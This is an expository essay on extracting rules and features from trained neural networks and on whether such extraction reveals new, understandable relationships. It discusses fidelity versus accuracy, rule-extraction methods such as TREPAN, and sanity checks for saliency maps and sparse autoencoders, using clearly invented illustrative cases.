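# Whether knowledge extracted from a neural network can reveal new relationships that people can understand

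## What the claim says and what would make it true

Knowledge extraction means turning what a trained neural network has learned into a rule, an equation, a named feature or a concept that a person can inspect. A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following written instructions, and it can do the task well even when nobody, including its makers, can say how. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) traces the practice to the end of the 1980s, when Gallant used a network as the knowledge base of an expert system and wrote a routine that extracted if-then rules from it to explain the system's conclusions.

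For some time, explanation remained the main motive for extracting rules. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, argued that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some means of explanation. In their chapter of *Clinical applications of artificial neural networks* (2001), edited by Dybowski and Gant, the same three researchers gave six reasons for extracting rules, including the induction of scientific theories. They wrote that networks can "discover previously unknown dependencies and relationships in data sets", and thought this mattered most in medicine, where the factors behind a diagnosis may interact in ways that no practitioner has recognised. The network stores such relationships as long lists of numbers, so somebody must extract them before they can be used in a theory.

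Fu stated the claim more precisely in *Knowledge Discovery Based on Neural Networks*, an article in Communications of the ACM, by distinguishing two senses of discovery. Fu accepted that, in a broad sense, any network that succeeds at its task has made a discovery. In a strict sense, it has made one only if what it learned can be expressed in a form people understand. The dispute is about the strict sense, because almost any successful network meets the broad one.

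Researchers first made this claim about small networks and now make it about deep ones. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still describes networks as predicting accurately without revealing the regularities behind their predictions. *Explainable AI* (2026) says that the representations inside deep networks may reveal new principles "if extracted properly", so the claim depends largely on what counts as proper extraction. Researchers have made similar claims about the chess program AlphaZero, whose concepts they taught to grandmasters, and about a network that detects Alzheimer's disease.

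### What there is to extract

Craven and Shavlik, in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, describe a network small enough to read by eye. It has one output and five inputs, each either on or off. The inputs have weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, which determine how much each one counts. The output is on if the weights of the inputs that are on add up to more than 9. One extracted rule is that the output is on if the first and second inputs are on and the fifth is off, because the first two weights add up to 10 and the third and fourth inputs cannot lower that total. In the second rule, the output is on if the first and third inputs are on and the fifth is off. In the third, it is on if the first, second and third inputs are all on. Together, the three rules reproduce the network exactly.

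In a real network, the weights are set by training rather than by a person. The training procedure repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the right answers and adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Even in the 1990s, networks typically had hundreds or thousands of weights. They also had hidden units between input and output, each computing a sum like the one above from the results of the units before it. The numbers that the hidden units produce for a given input are the network's activations. Activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

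Such a network is hard to understand partly because of its size, but there are other reasons. Craven and Shavlik point out that the effect of one input may depend on the values of the others, so it can't be determined in isolation. They add that a quantity meaningful to an expert is usually represented by a pattern across many hidden units, rather than by a single unit or weight, and that each unit contributes to many such patterns.

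Researchers have several tools for getting around this. A surrogate is a simple model, such as a short decision tree, that they train to imitate the network's outputs and then interpret in place of the network. A probe is a small model that they train to predict a known quantity, such as sentence length, from the activations. Probes have shown that activations hold a lot of information, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* against concluding too much from its presence, because a network may encode a quantity without using it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, without needing a list of known quantities. A feature is a direction or component of the activations that researchers treat as standing for something. They look at what activates a feature and try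 to name it.

Attribution scores how much each input or feature contributed to an output. The survey *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries* (Roscher, Bohn and colleagues, 2019) describes a widely used method that fits a simple linear model around a single case and uses that model's weights as the scores. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits given numbers. The numbers can be raw data, with no network involved, or a network's outputs or activations, in which case the formula is a candidate description of the network.

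### Fidelity and accuracy

An extracted rule can go wrong in two directions, and each has its own measure. Write N(x) for the network's output on an input x, R(x) for the rule's output and h(x) for the correct answer. In the form that Zhou gives them, over a set of test inputs:

fidelity = 1 − Prob( R(x) ≠ N(x) )

accuracy = 1 − Prob( R(x) ≠ h(x) )

Fidelity is thus the share of inputs on which the rule agrees with the network, and accuracy the share on which it is right.

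Suppose someone trains a network to spot poisonous mushrooms, using specimens from one wood where every red-capped mushroom has a ring on its stem and no brown-capped one does. The mushrooms with rings are the poisonous ones, but the network classifies by colour, which works equally well in that wood. Among four mushrooms from elsewhere, colour and ring don't always go together.

| Mushroom | Poisonous in fact | Network's output | Rule A: red means poisonous | Rule B: ring means poisonous |
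|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, ring | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Red, no ring | no | yes | yes | no |
| Brown, ring | yes | no | no | yes |
| Brown, no ring | no | no | no | no |

Rule A has 100% fidelity but only 50% accuracy, the accuracy expected from a coin flip. Rule B has 50% fidelity and 100% accuracy.

The gap between a rule's fidelity and its accuracy can't exceed the network's own error rate, because whenever the rule agrees with the network but is wrong, or disagrees with it but is right, the network is wrong. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik built surrogate trees for networks trained on heart-disease records. The trees had a fidelity of 94.1% and an accuracy of 81.8%, a gap of about 12 points, which is within the networks' error rate of 15.5%.

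If a network is right on 99% of cases, and someone who has never seen it writes a rule that is also right on 99% of them, the bound implies that the two agree on at least 98%. High fidelity to a very accurate network is therefore weak evidence that a rule describes how the network works, since any accurate rule would score about as well.

Zhou concluded that researchers had conflated two goals. Anyone who wants an accurate and readable classifier should disregard fidelity, because a rule that matches the network perfectly also copies its mistakes. If the goal is to understand the network, accuracy should be disregarded instead, since a rule that does better than the network cannot be a true account of it. This seems right as advice on building classifiers, but the discovery claim needs both accuracy and fidelity. A true and useful rule is welcome wherever it came from, but if the network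 did not hold the rule, finding it does not support the idea that networks hold unwritten knowledge. Fidelity also matters for a practical reason, which is that a network's good record on thousands of cases is a reason to believe an extracted rule only to the extent that the rule describes that network.

### Five conditions

For the claim to be true in a particular case, the network must contain a relationship that is new, true of the world, and understandable to people, and the extraction must represent it faithfully.

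Existing definitions tend to cover only some of these five conditions. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, covers two by defining the task as producing a description that is comprehensible and closely approximates the network's predictive behaviour. Mengaldo (2024), in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, goes further and wants scientists to recover the "machine view", meaning the data that a network relied on for its result, and compare it with what the field already believes. Where the two differ, there may be something to learn. He requires the machine view to be accurate, reproducible and understandable. He openly assumes that the network has learned something real about the phenomenon and that the machine view captures it. These assumptions correspond to the conditions of containment and truth, which a sceptic would most like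 to see tested.

An extracted relationship can meet any four of the five conditions and fail the other one. The following invented cases all concern a network that predicts which apple trees in an orchard will get canker, a bark disease.

Say the network receives nothing about a tree except its plot number, and has simply memorised which plots suffer. An analyst with a file of soil tests fits a surrogate to its outputs: canker strikes where the soil is short of some mineral. The rule matches the network on every tree, anyone can follow it, no one had noticed it before, and trials elsewhere bear it out. Yet the network contained nothing about soil. The discovery was in the analyst's file. (The case depends on checking faithfulness by outputs alone, which is how fidelity works. A check on the inner workings would have caught it.)

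A network might learn that a late frost brings canker to trees on heavy soil, while the extraction yields the rule that a late frost brings canker to any tree. The broader rule happens to be true, but the orchard had too few trees on light soil for the network to learn it. Although the link the network learned is new and easy to understand, the extracted rule states it too broadly. Anyone who relied on the network's track record to justify the rule for light soil would be right by accident.

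It is easier to construct a realistic example in which understanding fails. The extraction could produce a formula of four hundred terms that reproduces the network exactly and predicts canker in orchards the network never saw. The formula would be new, but if nobody could say what it meant, it would not yet be a discovery in Fu's strict sense.

If the extracted rule is that canker follows wet autumns, everything is in order except that growers have known it for generations.

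The last case is the dangerous one, because the extracted relationship is clear and new but false. One inspector covered the eastern slope and recorded every scar on the bark as canker. The network learned from his records that eastern trees are prone to the disease, and the extraction correctly reports what it learned, but the eastern trees are as healthy as the others. The inspector is a confounder, a factor that makes two things (here slope and recorded canker) vary together although neither causes the other. Reading the network more carefully would not reveal the error, because the network does contain the link. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) makes the general point that interpretability research is about interpreting "the *model*, not the *world*". Settling the matter takes new evidence from outside the training data, such as records from another inspector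 or another orchard.

The conditions are separable, but newness makes understanding harder. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) distinguishes interpreting a model, or working out what its parts represent, from explaining it, or connecting that interpretation with existing knowledge of the field. Roscher and colleagues also argue that an interpretation becomes an explanation only with the help of domain knowledge, which an algorithm usually cannot supply by itself. If so, the relationships that are easiest to explain are close to what people already know, and the more novel a finding is, the less existing knowledge there is to connect it with.

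### Grades of newness

Findings that count as "new" vary greatly in significance. The most demanding kind is a new variable, where extraction isolates a quantity that the network relies on but nobody had measured or named, perhaps some combination of bark thickness and sap flow. People then have to learn a concept before they can state any relationship that involves it. The next most demanding kind is a new link between known variables, as when growers have always recorded April rainfall and October canker but never connected them. Researchers working on rule extraction meant roughly this kind, and Craven and Shavlik wrote of features and relationships in the data "whose importance was not previously recognized".

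A less demanding version of the claim is that a network can reveal a known link in a new setting. Suppose growers know that a certain injury leads to canker in pear trees, and a network reveals the same link in apple trees. The finding may be very useful to apple growers, and the existing explanation probably applies to apples too, but the link between the injury and canker was already known.

Rediscovery, the extraction of a relationship that people had already stated, ranks lowest. *Knowledge Discovery Based on Neural Networks* includes an example. Researchers trained a network on 1,000 strings of symbols and extracted from it a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are allowed. The grammar classified all 65,535 test strings correctly, which is an impressive result for both fidelity and truth. But checking those classifications required a correct label for every string, so the people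 who set the test already had the grammar.

Rediscovering a known law is still useful because researchers can test whether an extraction method works by comparing its output with the right answer. If the method recovers known laws, there is some reason to trust it where the law is unknown, though how much is debatable. Researchers who know the answer also know which variables to supply, what form of rule to search for and when to stop looking, and they have none of that knowledge in a new field.

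How new a relationship is also depends on who is judging. It may be new to the researchers who extracted it but already published in a journal they do not read. Here, "new" means that nobody had stated the relationship before. Establishing this requires a literature search, and the result is never quite certain.

### Reading a network and asking one

Researchers can now get a relationship out of a neural network much more quickly by asking a language model, a network trained to produce text. It will propose a law on request, and the law may be a good one. An extracted relationship, however, describes a particular network, so anyone can check it against that network's weights, activations or outputs, and it ought to change if researchers retrain the network on altered data. A language model's proposal may draw on textbooks in its training data or on reasoning it does at the time, so it has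 to be judged on its merits, as a colleague's suggestion would be.

A predictive network and a language model can work together. In Mengaldo's scheme, the predictive network supplies the machine view, and a language model may then help the human experts think of reasons for it. Only the predictive network is examined.

Interpreters, which are networks trained to describe another network's activations in words, are harder to classify. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) examines whether they extract anything beyond their own training data or mainly recombine patterns in it. Its results, from a retrieval agent that does no training of its own, suggest that trained interpreters do not yet yield significant insights beyond what such retrieval can recover. A fluent description of an activation may therefore come more from the interpreter's training data than from the network it is supposed to describe.

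The 1990s claim is about reading knowledge that is already in a trained network. A law that a language model writes when asked may be clear, new and true, but we can't treat it as evidence that the weights already contained that law without separately examining the inside of the model.

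## Extracting if-then rules, and whether the network was needed

If-then rules were the first thing researchers extracted from trained networks. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on methods for extracting them, the earliest from 1988. Most of the papers appeared in the 1990s. Interest then declined and has recently returned, but the methods mostly suit networks with few hidden layers.

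There are two main ways to extract if-then rules from a neural network. In "decompositional" extraction, an analyst looks inside the network and works out, one unit at a time, which inputs turn that unit on. In "pedagogical" extraction, the analyst runs the network on many inputs and fits rules to the outputs, without looking inside.

### Reading rules from the weights

A unit with three yes/no inputs, a, b and c, might have weights of 2, 2 and 4. It comes on if the weights of the inputs that are on add up to more than 3. Three inputs give only eight cases to check.

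| a | b | c | Total | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | 0 | off |
| on | off | off | 2 | off |
| off | on | off | 2 | off |
| on | on | off | 4 | on |
| off | off | on | 4 | on |
| on | off | on | 6 | on |
| off | on | on | 6 | on |
| on | on | on | 8 | on |

The unit is on in five cases. In four of them c is on, and in the fifth, a and b are on and c is off. The table therefore reduces to one rule: the unit is on if c is on, or if both a and b are. This rule has a fidelity of 100%.

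The number of cases doubles with every extra input, and a unit with 30 inputs has more than a billion. Extraction programs therefore search through candidate conditions, shortest first, and check whether each one guarantees that the unit comes on, whatever the values of the remaining inputs. When all the weights are positive, the worst case is that the remaining inputs are all off. "c is on" passes this check because c alone brings the total to 4. "a is on" and "b is on" each fail with a total of 2, but "a and b are on" passes. The program can skip longer conditions that include c because the rule for c already covers them.

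Even this search grows quickly. A condition can require an input to be on, require it to be off or leave it out, so n yes/no inputs allow 3ⁿ conditions, as Craven points out. That is 27 for three inputs and about 3.5 billion for 20. Saito and Nakano, who published one of the first methods in 1988, limited the length of the conditions to keep the search manageable. Craven shows that this limit can make the extracted rules too broad. If the true rule requires one input to be on and three others to be off, a search that allows only two "off" requirements may accept a rule that omits the third.

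Some rules are short only when they are stated as a count. For example, a unit with ten inputs of equal weight might come on when at least five of them are on. Written with just "and" and "or", this rule needs 252 conditions, one for each way of choosing five inputs from ten. Written as "at least 5 of these 10", it needs one. Duch, Setiono and Żurada, in *Computational Intelligence Methods for Rule-Based Data Understanding*, note that threshold units implement these m-of-n rules naturally. *Understanding the data* describes one procedure for finding them, which groups a unit's links by similar weight and gives every link its group's average. It then drops the groups that don't affect the output, readjusts the thresholds and writes one rule per unit. The averaging keeps the rules short, but it also means they describe a simplified version of the network.

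A network with hidden units needs one more step. The analyst writes rules for the output in terms of the hidden units, writes rules for each hidden unit in terms of the inputs, and substitutes the second set into the first. If the output comes on whenever a certain hidden unit does, and that unit comes on when a and b are on, then the output comes on when a and b are on. But the activations of real hidden units can usually take any value in a range, so "on" has no exact meaning.

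Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995), in *NeuroRule*, dealt with this by simplifying the network before extracting rules from it. They used made-up records of people, each with nine attributes such as age, salary, commission, education and make of car. A formula assigned each person to group A or group B. In the case they describe most fully, group A consists of people under 40 who earn 50,000 to 100,000, people from 40 to 59 who earn 75,000 to 125,000, and people 60 or over who earn 25,000 to 75,000. They generated 1,000 records, added random noise and trained a network on them.

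The trained network had 386 links. Lu and colleagues removed the links that mattered least, retrained the network and repeated this for as long as its accuracy stayed above 90%, which left 17 links and three hidden units. They then sorted each hidden unit's activations into two or three clusters and, after checking that accuracy did not suffer, replaced each activation with its cluster's average. That left 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 possible combinations of clusters, few enough to list by hand with the output for each. Lastly, they worked out which inputs lead to each cluster and substituted those inputs for the clusters, which gave if-then rules linking inputs to outputs.

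The extraction produced four rules for group A and put everyone else in group B, which together is equivalent to the formula. C4.5rules, which learns a decision tree (a branching series of questions that ends in a class) directly from the records and turns it into rules, produced 18 rules. Three of the four extracted rules use commission, which is not in the formula. In these records, people have zero commission exactly when they earn 75,000 or more, so the network could use commission in place of a salary threshold. The rules would misclassify some people in a population where high earners also received commission.

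On a harder formula, which also involved education, Lu and colleagues extracted five rules, while C4.5rules produced 20. Two of the five matched parts of the formula exactly. In a test on 10,000 records, the other three were correct for 92%, 89% and 78% of the people they assigned to group A. C4.5rules also used the make of car, which was irrelevant to a person's group.

The extracted rules were clearly more compact but not clearly more accurate, although Lu and colleagues wrote that such rules usually make fewer errors than those from decision trees. In their results for eight formulas, the pruned networks beat C4.5 on three, lost on four and tied on one. The networks had been more accurate before pruning. None of the rules could have been new, because the labels came from formulas that other researchers had already published.

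Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, also work through the network layer by layer, but don't prune it. Their system fits a small decision tree that predicts the output from the activations of the last hidden layer. It then predicts each condition in that tree, such as whether a unit's activation is at or below −0.372, from the layer below, and repeats this down to the inputs. The collected rules form a logic program. For a tiny network trained to detect whether two yes/no inputs differ, the program has six rules, which a reader can follow from the inputs to the answer.

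The extracted program grows in proportion to the network, and Trieu and Son concede that a large one may be difficult to read by eye. They suggest analysing it instead. In one experiment, only two of the ten inputs affected the label, and these appeared most often in the extracted program. In another, a count of how often each hidden unit appeared suggested that most of them did little, and a network with 10 hidden units instead of 128 was just as accurate. Such counts are useful to an engineer, but they don't describe how the inputs relate to the label. The count in the first experiment shows which two inputs matter, but not that the label depends on whether they differ.

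Trieu and Son's measure of fidelity also leaves some uncertainty about how closely the program follows the network, because it compares their accuracies rather than their outputs case by case. For the best design, the program's accuracy was 94% and the network's was 96.3%, so the two could agree on anywhere from about 90% to 98% of cases. As in the 1995 experiments, the researchers had written the formula that produced the labels, so there was no new relationship to find.

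### Fitting rules to the network's outputs

The best-known method that treats the network as a black box is TREPAN, the program Craven and Shavlik used to build the surrogate trees for heart disease described earlier. TREPAN uses the network as an oracle, meaning that it can query the network for answers any number of times. It doesn't use the network's weights, so it works on any kind of network and on any other opaque classifier.

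TREPAN first runs the network on the training examples and replaces their labels with the network's outputs. It then looks for the question that best separates the examples by output. It tries to extend that question into an m-of-n question, such as whether at least two of three symptoms are present, and adds conditions as long as the separation improves.

An ordinary tree learner runs short of examples as the tree grows. The heart data cover 303 patients, so after four questions that each divide the patients evenly, only about 19 remain on each branch for choosing the next question. TREPAN uses at least 1,000 examples to choose each question. When a branch has too few real patients, it makes up more who fit the answers given so far and gets their labels from the network. It draws each feature's value separately and at random, according to how common that value is in the training data, so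 some made-up patients may have combinations of values that no real patient has.

To decide which branch to extend next, TREPAN gives every node n of the tree a score:

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity(n) is how often the tree agrees with the network on those inputs. If 30% of inputs reach a node and the tree agrees with the network on 80% of them, the node scores 0.3 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.06. If 5% reach a second node and the tree agrees on half of them, that node scores 0.025. TREPAN therefore extends the first node, even though the tree agrees with the network less often at the second. TREPAN stops when the branches are nearly uniform or the tree has 15 questions.

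Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four real datasets: the heart patients, votes in Congress, and two collections of DNA sequences. They compared it with C4.5 and ID2-of-3, two programs that learn trees directly from the data. C4.5 tests one feature at a time, while ID2-of-3 can use m-of-n tests, as TREPAN does. All figures except those in the last two columns are accuracies.

| Data | Network | C4.5 | ID2-of-3 | TREPAN | TREPAN's fidelity | Questions in tree, C4.5 / TREPAN |
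|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 87.8% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than both kinds of directly learned tree on all four datasets, and the differences were statistically significant on all but the promoters dataset. TREPAN's trees also had fewer questions, but the questions were longer. If every condition is counted separately, C4.5's trees were simpler than TREPAN's on three of the four datasets, though only slightly on the votes dataset.

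Craven and Shavlik gave scientific discovery as one of their motives, and a discovery about heart disease or DNA would have mattered. But they measured the trees' accuracy, fidelity and size, using size as a stand-in for comprehensibility. They don't report what any cardiologist or biologist thought of the trees. A tree with ten questions and 91.4% accuracy might include something geneticists had missed, or it might contain only what they already knew.

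A recent system, *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026), has the same gap. It shares its name with the 1995 method but is unrelated to it, and it does not examine the inside of the network. Instead, it evolves a population of 100 rule sets over 200 generations, recombining them, altering them at random and favouring those that match the network's output on the most inputs. Kodavanti and colleagues applied it to networks trained on records of breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. They argue that short rule sets are easier for experts to check, but they print no rule extracted from the medical data and report no such check.

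Two of these four systems were tested on formulas that people had written beforehand. The other two were tested on real data, but no one in the field judged the rules. The experiments show that extracted rules can be compact and accurate, but none tested whether a rule was new.

### Mining the data directly

A more basic objection to extracting rules from a network is that we could look for them in the training data instead, since whatever the network has learned came from there. If training draws on a dataset and on nothing else that bears on the question, the network cannot hold more information about the world than the dataset does. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. At best, the network holds part of the information in the data, in a form that is hard to read.

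The premise is right, but information in a dataset can be hard to extract. Craven notes that infinitely many models are consistent with any fixed set of examples. Every learning program therefore has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to produce some models rather than others, so two programs can derive different rules from the same records. On some problems, a network's bias suits the task better than a tree learner's.

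Whether the network is needed also depends on which of the two goals Zhou distinguished the extraction is meant to serve. Explaining a particular network requires that network, but someone who wants to learn about heart disease can choose among tools, and Zhou accepts that they should use another program if it is more accurate on the problem. For four of the eight formulas in the 1995 experiments, that program would have been C4.5.

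The discovery claim is about learning from data, so its defenders have to answer the objection that the network wasn't needed. They can say that a network smooths out noise, makes a hard search feasible, or in some cases generates the data itself.

Suppose ten patients have almost identical test results, and the records list eight as ill and two as healthy because of clerical errors. A program that learns rules from the records may add conditions just to classify those two as healthy. A network trained on the same records will often smooth over the errors and classify all ten as ill, so a program that learns from the network's outputs has no exceptions to fit. But the two patients may really have been healthy. Smoothing removes rare exceptions along with errors, so it occasionally removes a discovery.

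TREPAN's results fit this account, since it did better than ID2-of-3, which uses the same kind of test but learns from the raw labels. However, TREPAN also had an unlimited supply of made-up examples, and the experiment does not show which advantage made the difference.

Kodavanti and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, evolving rules in the same way from the same inputs, once to match the network's outputs and once to match the labels in the data. They split each of their three datasets in three ways into ordinary cases, used for training and testing, and extreme cases, used only for testing. This gave nine comparisons on each kind of case. They also repeated the experiment with a reward for short rule sets, and again using random inputs labelled by the network instead of the real ones.

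| How they fitted rules to the network | More accurate than data-fitted rules on ordinary cases | More accurate than data-fitted rules on extreme cases |
|---|---|---|
| Real inputs, any length | 7 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Real inputs, both kinds kept short | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Random inputs, any length | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9, with one tie |

With no limit on length, rules fitted to the network generalised better than rules fitted to the data, but only by an average of 0.6 percentage points on ordinary cases and 1.5 on extreme ones. These rule sets were also unreadable, with averages of 39 to 197 conditions. When Kodavanti and colleagues rewarded shorter rules, the averages fell to between 1.5 and 14 conditions, and fitting to the network no longer gave any advantage. They suggest that a limit on length stops rules from fitting outliers. If so, it provides the same benefit as the network without needing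 one. The short rules are the ones that matter for discovery, because a list of 197 conditions is too long for anyone to learn from.

The results with random inputs also support the objection. The network was the only source of labels for these inputs, and the rules always did worse on ordinary cases than rules fitted to the data. Kodavanti and colleagues attribute this to the network being unreliable where it had seen little data. By their account, a network can replace its training data when the data are unavailable, but the resulting rules are somewhat worse.

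One of their results looks much more impressive, but the network contributed very little to it. On the extreme breast-cancer cases in one of the three divisions, the network was right 75.9% of the time and the rules fitted to it were right 90.9% of the time. Rules fitted to the data alone scored 89.2%, so nearly all of the improvement came from using simple rules. Rules that are 15 points more accurate than a network must also disagree with it on at least 15% of cases. They may be excellent rules, but on those cases their success came from something other than what the network contained.

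There is a stronger case for using a network to help search for rules. Decision-tree programs usually pick one feature at a time, choosing the one that best predicts the label. This fails when features are informative only in combination. If the label is "yes" exactly when one of two inputs is high and the other is low, knowing either input alone leaves the chances at fifty-fifty, so the program has no basis for picking it. Trieu and Son used data of this kind, with ten random inputs between 0 and 1. They rounded the inputs to 0 or 1 to compute the label, which depended on two inputs in one dataset and three in the other.

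| Inputs that matter | Decision tree learned from the data | Networks | Programs extracted from the networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of ten | 84.4% | 95.1–96.3% | 92.6–94.0% |
| Three of ten | 52.3% | 90.3–92.3% | 80.7–83.4% |

With three relevant inputs, the tree learned directly from the data did little better than chance. The extracted programs were about 30 percentage points more accurate, although Trieu and Son built them with much the same type of tree learner. Training a network first let them replace one search that was too hard for such a learner with many smaller, manageable ones.

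This is the best evidence here that a network can be needed, but only in comparison with a particular alternative. Ten inputs contain only 120 sets of three, and a program that tried every set would have found the formula almost at once. Somebody would have had to think of looking for sets of three, though, and the number of sets grows quickly. A thousand inputs contain 166 million sets of three and 41 billion sets of four. A network would be useful for problems of that size if it could still learn the pattern, which Trieu and Son did not test. Using a network also doesn't remove the difficulty in general. Zhou cites a proof that extracting rules from a trained network and extracting them directly from data are both, in many cases, NP-hard, which means that no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the problem grows.

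The objection that rules could be mined directly from the data, without a network, is harder to apply to self-play, because there is no dataset to begin with. AlphaZero learned chess from games against itself. Those games could be saved and mined, but they are worth mining only because the network that played them had become so good. Everything AlphaZero learned was already implied by the rules of chess, but it can still be new to people, just as a theorem can be new even though its axioms imply it.

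Self-play is an extreme case of reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives an occasional score and is never given the right answer for each situation. Craven cited reinforcement learning as a case where someone who wants readable results might still choose a network. In a common version, the learner must represent a continuous-valued function and update it after every experience, and he knew of few if any rule-learning programs that could do both. So he applied TREPAN to a network that two other researchers had already trained to control elevators.

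This defence works only where a simulator or a set of rules can stand in for the world. Chess has exact rules and the elevator network came with simulation software, but medicine has nothing comparable. TREPAN can generate any number of artificial heart patients, but the network labels them using what it learned from 303 real ones. Even where there is a simulator, the extracted rules describe the simulator first, and someone would still have to test Craven's elevator rules in a real building.

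## How an extracted rule can misdescribe the network

Even where a network is needed, a rule that misdescribes it can score well on fidelity. A fidelity of 95% means that the rule and the network disagree on 5% of cases, but it doesn't show which cases those are. Two rules that agree with each other on nearly every case also get nearly the same score.

### Two rules with high fidelity

Suppose a network predicts which patients will respond to a drug. Doctors have long made this prediction using a blood marker, x1, expecting patients who have it to respond. Nobody has noticed that a rare gene variant, x2, reverses this relationship, so that carriers respond only if they lack the marker. The network has learned both the usual relationship and its reversal. An analyst extracts the rule "patients respond if they have the marker" and tests it on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom carry the variant.

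| Marker (x1) | Variant (x2) | Patients | Network's prediction | Rule's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 475 | responds | responds |
| no | no | 475 | doesn't respond | doesn't respond |
| yes | yes | 25 | doesn't respond | responds |
| no | yes | 25 | responds | doesn't respond |

The rule has a fidelity of 95%, yet it contains only what doctors already knew. The network's one new relationship, the interaction between marker and variant, appears only in the 5% of cases where the rule and the network disagree. Methods that favour short rules tend to make this error, because including a rare exception makes a rule longer and raises its fidelity only slightly. Relationships that nobody has written down are also more likely to be rare, since people have had more chances to notice the common ones.

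Testing more patients of the same kind would not help, because fidelity would still be about 95% even with 100,000 of them. Testing only carriers would expose the error, because the rule's fidelity is zero for them. An analyst who doesn't suspect the variant can start from the disagreements and look for what those 50 patients have in common. If the disagreements were random, about 5% of them would involve carriers, but here all of them do.

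In another case, a network predicts which nights will kill the seedlings in a nursery. Its inputs include whether the air temperature fell below zero and whether frost formed, and these agree on 980 of 1,000 nights. The network uses the temperature and gives frost no weight, but the extracted rule is that seedlings die after a frost. The rule has a fidelity of 98%, higher than the drug rule's, even though frost has no effect on the network's predictions. A grower who believed the rule might try to keep the leaves dry instead of heating the greenhouse.

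The rule disagrees with the network on all 20 nights when the inputs differ, which reveals the error. If 20 are too few, the analyst can create more by changing one input at a time in the record of an ordinary night. Changing the frost entry never alters the output, while changing the temperature entry always does. Some of these made-up nights may be physically impossible, and a network can behave erratically on inputs unlike its training data, as Kodavanti and colleagues suspected theirs did.

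### Explanations that come from somewhere else

An extracted rule or feature can seem plausible because of something other than what the network learned. One way to check is to repeat the extraction on a network that has learned nothing and see whether the result changes.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested saliency maps for image classifiers. A saliency map is a picture that highlights the pixels an attribution method scores as most important to the network's output. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so there was no real link between image and label to learn.

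Maps based on plain gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly, changed substantially in both tests. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works backward through the network, did not change no matter how many layers had random weights. With two other methods, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the signed scores used to draw the map no longer correlated with the originals.

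These maps largely traced the edges of objects in the picture. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, produced very similar images. Someone who sees a bird's outline highlighted may conclude that the network relied on the bird, when the outline came from the edges in the photograph.

Failing this check is not always conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the images. When pictures had two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. A picture with a single object may have only one sensible place to highlight, so similar maps from the trained and random networks are weaker evidence that the method's output doesn't depend on the network.

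Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same check to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on the activations of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on those of copies whose weights they had replaced with random noise of the same mean and variance. They then scored a sample of features from each autoencoder. A language model described each feature from passages that activate it, then used only that description to judge which highlighted words actually activate the feature.

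On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. When Heap and colleagues fed the trained network fresh noise in place of each word, scores fell to roughly chance, so the test was not so easy that anything would pass it.

A random network has learned nothing about language, but its input text has structure, and some of that structure survives the random layers. The features from randomised networks tended to respond to one word or a few words, which makes them easy to describe. In trained networks, but not in randomised ones, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words. The usual score did not capture this effect of training. A feature with a convincing label may accurately describe the activations and still reflect the text rather than anything the network learned.

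Some evidence also supports the scores. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the scores clearly separated trained one-layer networks from random ones, and they found a wider gap in their own smallest models than in their largest. They also cite a study in which autoencoders extracted considerably more structure from chess games when the underlying network was trained.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the autoencoder rather than the network, holding some of the autoencoder's components at or near random values throughout training. These partly random autoencoders scored close to normal ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on how well single features predict known concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and on editing the network's behaviour through the autoencoder's features (0.73 against 0.72).

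Nobody has a list of a real network's true features to check the extracted ones against. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. All four autoencoder designs they tested accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. As in the drug example, the overall score was respectable even though the rare items were missing, because the designs found almost exclusively the most frequent features.

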